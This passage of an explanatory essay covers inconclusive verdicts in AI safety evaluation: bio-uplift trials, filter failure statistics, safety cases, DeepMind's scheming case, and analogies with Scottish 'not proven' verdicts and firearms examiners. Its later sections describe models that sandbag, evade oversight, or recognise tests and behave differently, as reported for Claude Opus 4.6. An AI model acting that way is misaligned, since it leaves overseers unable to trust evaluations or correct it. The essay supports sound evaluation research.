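The pass on the main outcome offers limited reassurance because almost nobody completed the core tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2%), as did five with only the web (6.6%). Even if the models had tripled the web-only rate to about 20%, they would have added only 13 percentage points, which is below the margin. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the web-only rate, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A developer who had defined meaningful help as a doubling of the success rate would have to call the same data inconclusive.

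A harm margin therefore needs to specify both a size and whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. A margin in percentage points suits a task that many novices can already do, but on a very hard task a model can multiply the number of successful attackers and still stay within the margin. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, and they acknowledge that the trial was underpowered because so few people succeeded.

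Their cell-culture result also shows that a statistically significant effect is not necessarily a fail. Among the 128 participants who attended almost every session, success was a statistically significant 17 points higher with the models. But the interval ran from about +1 to +32, so the trial did not establish that the effect was above 15 points. The models also helped participants get further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion but gave a modest benefit, which is fair for models of mid-2025. The passes are weak evidence about the much stronger models that developers have released since.

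On computer-based tasks, the result was a clear fail if meaningful help is defined as a doubling of accuracy. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is above the margin of 2. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models beat experts who had only the web.

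The study has weaknesses. Ten participants switched between working with and without the models, a few found some of the questions online, and everyone knew whether they had a model. These problems seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

The two studies are compatible, because answering questions about laboratory work is a different skill from doing it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory trials, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical execution separately. A developer that tested only one of these skills could get a misleading verdict on the whole threshold. Ashgrove would have to say beforehand which skills its threshold covers, and what the verdict is if the model fails on planning but passes on execution.

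### Rules with no room for "inconclusive"

Under some developers' rules, a model passes when the evidence that it is dangerous is weak. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights with 527 participants. Non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks with or without an unreleased model, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used it. The model counted as giving "material uplift" only if it improved at least one score by a statistically significant amount that was also at least 10% of that score's range. It had to do so both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones.

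Fixing these criteria in advance and requiring an effect of meaningful size were both good practice. But the rule has only two outcomes, and anything short of demonstrated uplift counts as no material uplift. That puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. It also gives developers an incentive to run small trials, since a harmful effect is less likely to be statistically significant with fewer participants. Only the radiological plans met the criteria. After Amazon added radiological safeguards and repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Under this rule, that means only that the second test did not demonstrate uplift. To show that the remaining effect was small, Amazon would need an interval wholly below the margin.

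Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial. Before releasing the weights of its model Beam, the company gave 20 people without a science background five hours each to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the K3 users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4, and K3 users averaged 6.6, mostly because one of them scored 56. Reflection AI acknowledged that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant, but concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices.

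The trial cannot support that conclusion. It had no group without a model, so nobody can tell how much either model helped. And if one of ten Beam users scores above zero, the true share among similar people could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The verdict on uplift should be "inconclusive". Reflection AI also relied on knowledge tests, refusal tests and comparisons with other open models. These may support its narrower claim that Beam adds little to the risk from models already available, but the trial adds almost no support for that claim.

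The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves room for the same mistake. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) states that a simulated attack can establish low risk by showing that a model "does not appear to enable threat scenarios". A trial of only ten people would often meet that description. The document also calls for enough statistical power to detect meaningful effects, and developers should require this for any pass.

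### Rare failures and the rule of three

Uplift trials count events that are fairly common, such as a novice completing a task. A filter that blocks hazardous requests may fail only once in many thousands of attempts, and testers may never see it happen. Suppose Ashgrove's filter fails at a rate *p* and the company makes *n* independent attempts to get past it. The chance that every attempt is blocked is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

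(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the *rule of three*, if a system has no failures in n attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean attempts, meaning attempts without a failure, Ashgrove can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If its limit is 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean attempts. With 3,000, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so the verdict would be inconclusive. A single failure raises the requirement from 30,000 attempts to about 47,000. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion clean flight hours.

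An automated system can make 30,000 attempts quickly, but they count as 30,000 only if they are independent. If Ashgrove wrote 300 hazardous requests and had a program reword each one a hundred times, the filter would probably treat most versions of a request alike. The test might then provide little more evidence than 300 attempts, which would support a limit of 1% on the failure rate. The number of users also matters, because if people send the released model 10 million hazardous requests, a filter that fails on 1 in 10,000 would let a thousand through.

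The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble those the filter will receive after release, and attackers have an incentive to send different ones. Suppose one phrasing in 10 million always defeats the filter. A test of 30,000 random requests would miss it 99.7% of the time, and the resulting bound would be correct for random requests. But an attacker who searches for that phrasing and finds it can share it with others and use it in every request, so the filter would fail 100% of the time for that attacker.

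The ways people use a model also change. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Repeating the original test thousands of times would have estimated the 5% rate more precisely without showing what the model could do with better tools. Test results can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

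Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is sceptical that current methods can make advanced AI safe. They conclude that evaluations can establish what a model can do but never the limit of what it can do. They are right about a model's full potential. For misuse, though, they accept that in principle testers need only do better than the likely attackers. Ashgrove's testers have some advantages over an amateur, since they can switch off the model's refusals or retrain it to be as dangerous as possible. They lose those advantages if Ashgrove publishes the weights, and may never have had them against a government's experts.

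## Judging a safety case and the evidence behind it

Suppose Ashgrove repeats its trial with 116 people in each group, and the model passes. The company still has to argue that what those volunteers did shows what novices in general could do after the release, and a reviewer has to decide whether that argument holds.

### An inability argument

An *inability argument* concludes that a model cannot do some harmful thing. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, build safety cases from claims, evidence and arguments that connect the two. Most steps in an argument also need a *warrant*, a side-claim that explains why the step is justified. Ashgrove's argument might look like this:

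| Part | Ashgrove's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives novices no meaningful help with the hazardous task |
| Evidence | In the second trial, the whole interval for the model's effect was below 15 points |
| Warrants | The stand-in task is about as hard as the hazardous one; the volunteers tried as hard as attackers would; the model performed as well as it could |

The evidence supports the claim only if all three warrants are true, so a reviewer should spend most of the time on them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that novices elsewhere completed the task with the model's help. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. For example, if some of the web-only volunteers secretly used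 the model, the trial would understate its help. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence, even if accepted, supports the claim, such as the possibility that paid volunteers tried less hard than attackers would.

If a rebutting defeater holds up, the model fails. Undermining and undercutting defeaters remove the grounds for a pass without showing that the model is dangerous, so they make the verdict inconclusive.

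### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby turned the search for defeaters into a method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The developer builds a positive case, in which every step follows logically from the claims and evidence below it. Developers and reviewers then look for defeaters and try to answer them. Finally, they record the remaining doubts, and someone decides whether the risk from those doubts is acceptable.

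The goal is an *indefeasible* justification, one where "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". This differs from a high probability, because a claim can be 95% likely while a serious objection to it is still unanswered. The method also measures how much each piece of evidence changed the probability of the claim. If Ashgrove's team was 90% sure that the model was harmless before the trial and 92% sure afterwards, the claim is probable, but the trial added little support for it.

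Each defeater affects the status of the claim it targets:

| Outcome of the investigation | Status of the claim |
|---|---|
| Reviewers refute the defeater | Stands, if no other defeater remains |
| They confirm it, and it contradicts the claim outright | False |
| They confirm it, and it casts doubt on the claim | Unsupported |
| They can neither refute nor confirm it | Unsupported |

"Unsupported" is Assurance 2.0's inconclusive verdict. One unsupported claim at the bottom of a safety case leaves the top claim unsupported too. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to answer every doubt or change the system or the argument.

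The exception is *residual doubt*, a minor doubt that someone has examined and accepted. A developer under pressure could abuse this exception by labelling a serious defeater as minor. Barrett and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for residual doubts but does not explain how to do one. The method also sets no threshold for how weighty evidence must be, so a frontier safety policy that adopted it would have to add a risk assessment procedure and a threshold.

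### A cyberattack case

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on part of a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They concentrated on new types of attack, which developers cannot test a model for in advance, so the argument relied on a quick response. In the hypothetical example, the developer would detect a new type of attack within one day, revise its safety case within five, and take the model offline within one more. No earlier attack of a new type had done more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection, so an AI-enabled one supposedly wouldn't either.

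The argument had obvious defeaters. Hackers sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices. A rehearsal may show that the company can shut down its model in a day, but executives might hesitate in a real emergency when a shutdown would cost them money.

Late detection was also hard to accept as a residual doubt, because doing so would require estimating the damage from an undetected attack, and nobody can do that well for a kind of attack nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggested relying more on resilience, the ability to limit damage from whatever happens. Developers will have the same difficulty estimating damage whenever they rely on monitoring after release to catch dangers they could not foresee.

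### Putting numbers on confidence

Some methods assign a probability to each claim and multiply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative probabilities of 60% to quick detection, 90% to quick revision and 80% to quick shutdown. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the four warrants gave an overall confidence of only about 20%.

They also used a more cautious method, the *sum of doubts*, which adds up the chances that each part is false and subtracts the total from 100%. The result is a minimum confidence that holds however the parts are related. Here the doubts totaled more than 100%, so the minimum was zero. For 95% confidence by either method, each of the seven parts would have to be about 99.3% certain. These seven were a small fragment of a full case.

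This is the conjunction problem again, and it can give a vague argument a higher score than a careful one. An argument that rests on one claim with 90% confidence scores higher than one with seven claims at 98% each, which multiply to about 87%. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to raise the figures for careful work, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective.

They also tried to make the input probabilities less subjective by asking 50 simulated experts, all copies of a small OpenAI model, how likely various defeaters were to hold up. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but seven of the eight defeaters came out between 62% and 73%, so the estimates are little help in ranking them.

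Practitioners are sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an alternative method, counting defeaters. A case with ten known defeaters, eight of them resolved, scores 8|10. The count is easy to check, but it gives trivial and fatal defeaters the same weight.

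*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single measurement can capture confidence. They calculate probabilities only after checking that a case is sound, and use them mainly to compare versions of an argument and find its weak points. Barrett and colleagues found reliable figures hard to get, but thought that trying to produce them improved the case.

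A low probability estimate can still be a good reason to reject an argument. If every step is necessary and one is only 60% likely, the chance that they all hold cannot exceed 60%, whether or not the steps are independent. That is far below the 90.9% Ashgrove would need if a false clearance were ten times as bad as a false alarm. A high estimate is a weaker reason to accept an argument, because it leaves out defeaters nobody has thought of.

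### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. DeepMind argued that a model would need both *stealth*, the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans could, and basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and the situation it is in, to cause severe harm by scheming. It cited tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on both.

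Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for listing some defeaters itself. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which included any single incident causing losses above $1 billion. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that much of the world depends on.

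DeepMind had reasoned that a model would need exceptional stealth because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls.

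Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and neither accident shows that Google's controls would fail. But the CrowdStrike accident alone disproves the general claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If an honest mistake can get past a company's controls, a deliberate act might too.

The reviewers also found that the tests gave "moderate" support to DeepMind's claim that the model did not reliably show top-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak" support to its claim that the model lacked such stealth in real use. Their findings on situational awareness were similar. They added that developers are working to improve some of these abilities because they make products more useful. A safety case that depends on a model lacking these abilities will therefore expire, and it should specify what results would invalidate it.

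DeepMind acknowledged some defeaters without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. The top claim is therefore unsupported under Assurance 2.0, but this does not mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

The review was deliberately one-sided, since the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a decision or written it as research. They held the case to the stricter standard for a deployment decision, which may be unfair if it was a research paper. Still, anyone using the case to make a decision would need to know what "severe harm" and "internal deployment" meant.

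### When the test result itself is in doubt

DeepMind's case and Ashgrove's both assume that the model performed as well as it could in the tests. The testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, a problem called weak *elicitation*. The model may have *sandbagged*, meaning that it deliberately underperformed, or it may have recognised the test and behaved differently. All three are undercutting defeaters, because the score may be accurate and still not show what the model can or would do. If reviewers cannot rule them out, a clean result is inconclusive.

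Weak elicitation is the easiest of these to investigate, because testers can give the model better tools or more attempts and see whether its score rises. Sandbagging is harder to detect, since a model that hides an ability well gets the same score as a model without it. DeepMind's reviewers listed the lack of proof against sandbagging among their main objections. Absolute proof is probably unreasonable to require, but a developer should at least explain why sandbagging is unlikely.

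If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a clean result may be much weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose Ashgrove thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would act against its users, and runs a test that would catch such a model 95% of the time. If a safe model always passes, a clean result lowers the 10% to about 0.6%. Now suppose a dangerous model would recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever it did. It would then pass 52.5% of the time instead of 5%, and a clean result would lower the 10% only to about 5.5%.

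Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for scheming, faced this problem in January 2026. It received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another version two days later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often said that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time. It gave no formal assessment and stated that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

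The UK AI Security Institute also tested an early version, over three working days. It found no attempts to sabotage safety research, but warned that test recognition complicated its results. It compared the model with two predecessors:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested | 11.4% of interactions | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
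| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The new model mentioned tests less often but was much better at recognising them when asked. A developer that counted only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that later versions will continue this trend.

Anthropic published the system card within two weeks of giving Apollo access, and released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo. Another commentary, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, complains that Anthropic buried Apollo's result as a "procedural footnote" when it should have treated it as an alarm. The criticism of the disclosure is unfair, since Anthropic printed Apollo's statement in full under its own heading, but the criticism of the release decision is stronger. Anthropic had other evidence,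 including its own tests, trial use by staff and customers, and a report on sabotage risk that METR (2026) reviewed. But for Apollo's evaluation, the default after an inconclusive verdict was release. A developer could instead state before testing begins what it will do if an outside evaluator cannot reach a conclusion.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Even when nobody doubts the tests, the people writing a safety case may look mainly for evidence that supports it. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to the official review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

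The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as a "tick-box" exercise. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised a culture of "paper safety" and complained that safety cases were too long, used obscure language and had too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. His review recommended renaming them "risk cases".

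Ashgrove's forty harmless models could encourage the same complacency. AI developers also choose their own tests, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a developer hoping to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill may pick tasks less likely to reveal it.

Other critics doubt that safety cases work at all. British nuclear regulators adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire, and other industries followed, often after their own disasters. But Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, acknowledge that industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they help. Habli and colleagues reply to the Nimrod criticism that a safety case is a way of thinking about safety, and becomes bureaucracy when people treat it as just a document. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because a defender can always blame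 a failed safety case on the wrong way of thinking.

Assurance 2.0 offers a more practical reply, which is to appoint people to attack the case. Barrett and colleagues compare them to prosecutors, whose bias offsets the defence's. They recommend that the team that wrote the case challenge it first, followed by colleagues who had no part in it and then by outsiders. In one example they cite, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system might launch a missile by accident. Someone involved in the review said the reviewers found this partly because they had not started out believing the system was safe.

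The comparison with a trial is only partly right, because prosecutors can compel witnesses to testify, while DeepMind's reviewers had to work mostly from published documents. Outside critics can correct a developer's bias only if they see enough of the evidence to find what the developer missed.

### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

A sound and well-reviewed safety case can still go to an executive who does not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that this is becoming more likely because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write documents that look coherent even if no human understands them. They propose that the developer should have to show sufficient safety and that the decision-maker should also have to show sufficient understanding.

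The decision-maker would write a short case of their own, arguing that they understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the consequences of the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. They would have to reason through each one, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it, and say how they would revise it. Ashgrove's chief executive would not need to calculate the trial's interval, but should be able to explain what would happen to the safety case if the volunteers had given up early.

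Decision-makers could defer to experts but would have to say where they did so and why their trust was justified. They would also list what they did not understand and say whether the decision depended on it. Their understanding would get one of three verdicts: sufficient, sufficient subject to reservations, or insufficient. The middle verdict is a conditional pass, unlike an inconclusive verdict on a model.

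A team of four tried the method over twelve weeks by acting as safety experts and decision-makers. In the main trial, a fictional company called RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people, wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case, but that case relied on oversight inside Google that a customer would not have. Its threshold for severe harm was also far too high for RobotCorp, which wanted to keep losses below $10 million. DeepMind's reviewers had put severe harm at over $1 billion.

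The team therefore added controls, such as monitoring the agent's code, and listed 18 defeaters. By the end it had dealt with one of them, by replacing the argument that the defeater targeted. It also stopped asking whether to deploy the agent and asked instead whether to invest in better controls and more evidence, which was a less risky decision.

Relying on controls made some defeaters less serious. The team rated a model's ability to recognize tests as a severe problem for an inability argument but irrelevant to the arguments about controls. That seems too generous, because the company would have to test the controls by having a model try to defeat them, and a model that recognized the test and held back would make the controls look stronger than they were.

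The second trial was a thought experiment about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligent AI. Barrett and colleagues sketched how a decision-maker might show that they understood the book's argument. They found that the method still applied but had to rely more on theory and indirect evidence, because such AI systems do not exist yet.

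Most encouragingly, writing statements of understanding exposed gaps in the team members' knowledge of a case they had built themselves. But the team never ran the tests of understanding it had devised, and it had no evidence that RobotCorp's new controls would work. The people who developed the method also judged its success. The trials therefore suggest that the method can improve a safety case while people are writing it, but not that an executive who passed the tests would make better decisions. In a large company, the chief executive might defer to a technical director, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could justify relying on such a chain.

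## What courts and forensic laboratories learned from a third verdict

A chief executive who fully understands a safety case may still have to act on a finding of "inconclusive". Other institutions have long experience with a verdict between yes and no. Scottish criminal juries could return one for almost three centuries before Parliament abolished it, and firearms examiners in American crime laboratories still use one.

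### Scotland's "not proven"

Until 2026, a Scottish jury could find an accused person guilty, not guilty or "not proven". *Beyond Doubt* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022) traces this system, which nobody designed, to a 17th-century change in procedure. After the change, juries only found individual facts "proven" or "not proven", and the judge decided whether the accused was guilty. A trial in 1728 re-established the jury's right to find someone not guilty, but juries kept "not proven" as a second way to acquit.

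The two acquittals had the same legal effect. The accused went free, and prosecutors could not normally bring the charge again. Judges told juries that it made no difference which one they chose, and the appeal court warned judges that trying to explain the distinction was "highly dangerous". Juries still cared about the distinction, and between 2015 and 2020 not proven made up about 30% of all jury acquittals and about 36% of those in trials for sexual crimes.

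Defenders of the verdict thought it let a jury in a rape case acquit for lack of proof beyond reasonable doubt without implying that the complainer (the Scottish term for the alleged victim) had lied. They also thought it protected innocent people, because jurors who were unwilling to call a suspicious person "not guilty" might otherwise convict. Critics had opposed the verdict since the judge Lord Cockburn attacked it in 1846. They objected that it stigmatized people whom the state had failed to prove guilty, and that it tempted jurors to avoid a hard decision.

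Munro interviewed ten complainers whose cases had ended in a not proven verdict, and held a group discussion with five participants. Many understood that the jury had partly believed them, but this gave them little comfort. One compared the verdict to scoring 49% on a test with a pass mark of 50%, and would rather have scored 10%. Prosecutors struggled to explain the verdict to them because it had no definition. The sample was small, and nobody has good evidence on how the verdict affected the people it acquitted.

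### Sixty-four mock juries

The law prevents researchers from asking real Scottish jurors about their deliberations, so the Scottish Government paid for a large experiment with mock juries and published the results in 2019 as *Scottish jury research*. The experiment had 64 juries, made up of 863 members of the public. Each jury watched an hour-long film of a rape or assault trial, with actors as witnesses and a senior judge giving the usual directions, and then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. Half of the juries could choose between two verdicts and half between three. The researchers also varied the size of the jury and the majority it needed, and they deliberately made the evidence finely balanced.

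| Outcome | Juries with two verdicts | Juries with three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 3 | 4 |
| Not guilty | 24 | 2 |
| Not proven | Not available | 24 |
| No agreement in time | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 32 |

Juries almost never returned "not guilty" when "not proven" was available. The number of convictions hardly changed, though there were too few juries to detect anything but a large difference. After deliberating, 31% of individual jurors with two verdicts available favoured guilty, compared with 22% of those with three. The gap was similar before deliberation, so the third option itself seems to have drawn some jurors away from a conviction.

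The evidence for that finding is mixed, because the difference was statistically significant in the assault trial but not in the rape trial. Four earlier, less realistic experiments mostly pointed in the same direction, but the Scottish Government's review found a significant effect in only one of them. Chalmers and colleagues point out that even if the effect is real, nobody can tell whether the additional acquittals would go to innocent or guilty people.

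Jurors also disagreed about what the verdict meant. When asked what a jury should do if it thinks the accused is guilty but the evidence does not prove it beyond reasonable doubt, 70% chose not proven and 12% chose not guilty. Only 7% answered that it did not matter which, although that is what judges had been telling juries. In the deliberations, some jurors used not proven because they could not make up their minds, and others proposed it to end an argument. Several called it a "cop-out". One left the room to ask a researcher whether a jury split six to six should return it. Some wrongly believed that the accused could face a second trial after not proven but not after not guilty.

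Lorimer reports in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* that JUSTICE Scotland, a law reform group, did not think the government should base reforms on this research. This is a strong objection to using the research to predict how many more people juries would convict without the third verdict, but the researchers declined to make that prediction. It is a weaker objection to their findings about jurors' confusion, because the mock jurors heard the same directions as real jurors.

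### Why Scotland abolished it

The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* abolished the not proven verdict for new trials from 1 January 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*. In the same text, the justice secretary, Angela Constance, said the verdict was widely misunderstood, distressed complainers and left the accused with a lingering stigma. On the same date, the majority needed to convict rose from eight of the 15 jurors to ten.

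Parliament raised the majority because of concern that abolition would remove a protection against wrongful conviction. The Law Society of Scotland, the profession's main body, was still uneasy days before the change (*Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition*). Campaigners for rape victims feared instead that the higher majority would make convictions harder to get. In *Beyond doubt*, Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2025) note that no experiment has tested the combination of abolition and a higher majority, and suggest that its effects may be small.

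The old not proven verdict may also have kept better protections out of Scottish law. In 1978 an official committee decided that Scotland did not need extra safeguards against mistaken eyewitnesses, partly because juries could already return that verdict. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating an available "inconclusive" verdict as a safeguard, because the verdict alone does not stop anyone from misusing a model.

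### How firearms examiners use "inconclusive"

A gun leaves microscopic marks on the bullets it fires and on the cartridge cases it ejects. An examiner compares a cartridge case from a crime scene with others fired from a suspect's gun, and reports an *identification* (the same gun fired them), an *elimination* (different guns did) or an inconclusive result. The examiners' professional association divides inconclusive results into three grades. Grade A means some agreement between the individual marks, but too little for an identification. Grade B means neither agreement nor disagreement, and grade C means some disagreement, but too little for an elimination.

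Researchers can measure examiners' errors by sending them samples from known guns. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) tested 218 examiners on 15 sets of cartridge cases each. In five sets all the cases came from one gun, and in the other ten the questioned case came from a different gun of the same model. Examiners wrongly reported an identification in about 1% of the different-gun comparisons and an elimination in about 0.4% of the same-gun ones. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications, so the 1% average doesn't describe most examiners well.

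The FBI and Ames Laboratory, a government research centre, later ran a harder test with bullets as well as cartridge cases, using guns and ammunition likely to produce ambiguous marks. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports on 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners. The estimated false identification rate in different-gun comparisons was 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. The estimated false elimination rate in same-gun comparisons was 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases. The wider project (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) covered 20,130 comparisons, including some to check whether examiners agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers.

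Neither team counted inconclusive answers as errors, which makes these rates look more reassuring. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) states that researchers almost always treat such answers as correct.

### One set of answers, three error rates

Baldwin's examiners gave 2,178 answers about cartridge cases from different guns: 22 identifications, 1,421 eliminations and 735 inconclusives. The error rate depends on how the 735 inconclusives are counted. The table also gives the results for bullets in the FBI study, where examiners reported 20 identifications, 961 eliminations and 1,861 inconclusives.

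| Treatment of inconclusives | Baldwin and colleagues, cartridge cases | Monson and colleagues, bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22/2,178 = 1.0% | 20/2,842 = 0.7% |
| Leave them out | 22/1,443 = 1.5% | 20/981 = 2.0% |
| Count them as errors | 757/2,178 = 34.8% | 1,881/2,842 = 66.2% |

How inconclusives are counted even changes which group of examiners looks better. The FBI study has the lower error rate if inconclusives count as correct, and the higher one otherwise. Kaye's *FA Error Rate and PCAST Report* quotes the US President's science advisers, who in 2016 left inconclusives out and so put the error rate in Baldwin's study at 1 in 66. Baldwin's own method gives 1 in 99.

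An examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have a perfect record if those answers counted as correct. In Baldwin's study, 45 examiners answered "inconclusive" for all ten of their different-gun sets, while 96 never did. The sets were much alike, so the marks alone cannot explain the difference. Some examiners said they could not properly report an elimination when both guns were the same model, and others treated "inconclusive" and "elimination" as nearly interchangeable. A defendant's result could therefore depend on which laboratory examined the gun.

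### Is an inconclusive answer an error?

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that "inconclusive" can be a wrong answer. If the marks contain enough information to settle the question, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has made a mistake. If they don't, a definite answer is unjustified even when it happens to be right. A panel of experts could decide which samples contain enough information.

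The statisticians Heike Hofmann, Alicia Carriquiry and Susan VanderPlas recalculated the error rates in several studies and showed how much those rates depend on how inconclusives are treated. They distinguished an examiner's mistake from a failure of the whole process to establish whether a particular gun was involved. They were also troubled that examiners often answer "inconclusive" more readily when the guns are different, which makes it harder for an innocent gun owner to get an elimination than for the prosecution to get an identification against a guilty one.

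Examiners reply that some evidence is inadequate and that their professional rules require them to say so. Guns do sometimes leave poor marks, and examiners in Baldwin's study judged about 2.3% of the reference samples unsuitable for comparison. Poor marks could easily explain why 11 of 1,090 answers were inconclusive for same-gun sets, but not why about a third were inconclusive for different-gun sets. Laboratory policies and the difficulty of proving that two sets of marks differ are more likely explanations.

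In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) identify problems with the proposal for an expert panel. An examiner who correctly identified a gun could still be marked down because the panel thought the evidence was too weak. The panel could also be wrong, or change its mind. Guyll and colleagues prefer to treat an inconclusive answer as neither correct nor incorrect, because the examiner has made no claim about the gun. They would report how often examiners give inconclusive answers alongside the rates of correct and incorrect ones.

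Guyll and colleagues collected 1,811 decisions from 228 examiners, who made only six outright errors. But the examiners gave inconclusive answers in 36% of different-gun comparisons and 6.5% of same-gun ones. An inconclusive answer was therefore about 5.5 times as likely when the guns were different. If a juror starts out thinking the same gun and different guns are equally likely, an inconclusive answer should raise the probability of different guns to about 85%. A prosecutor who presents the result as neutral, or leaves it out, deprives the defence of useful evidence, and the researchers want prosecutors to disclose it.

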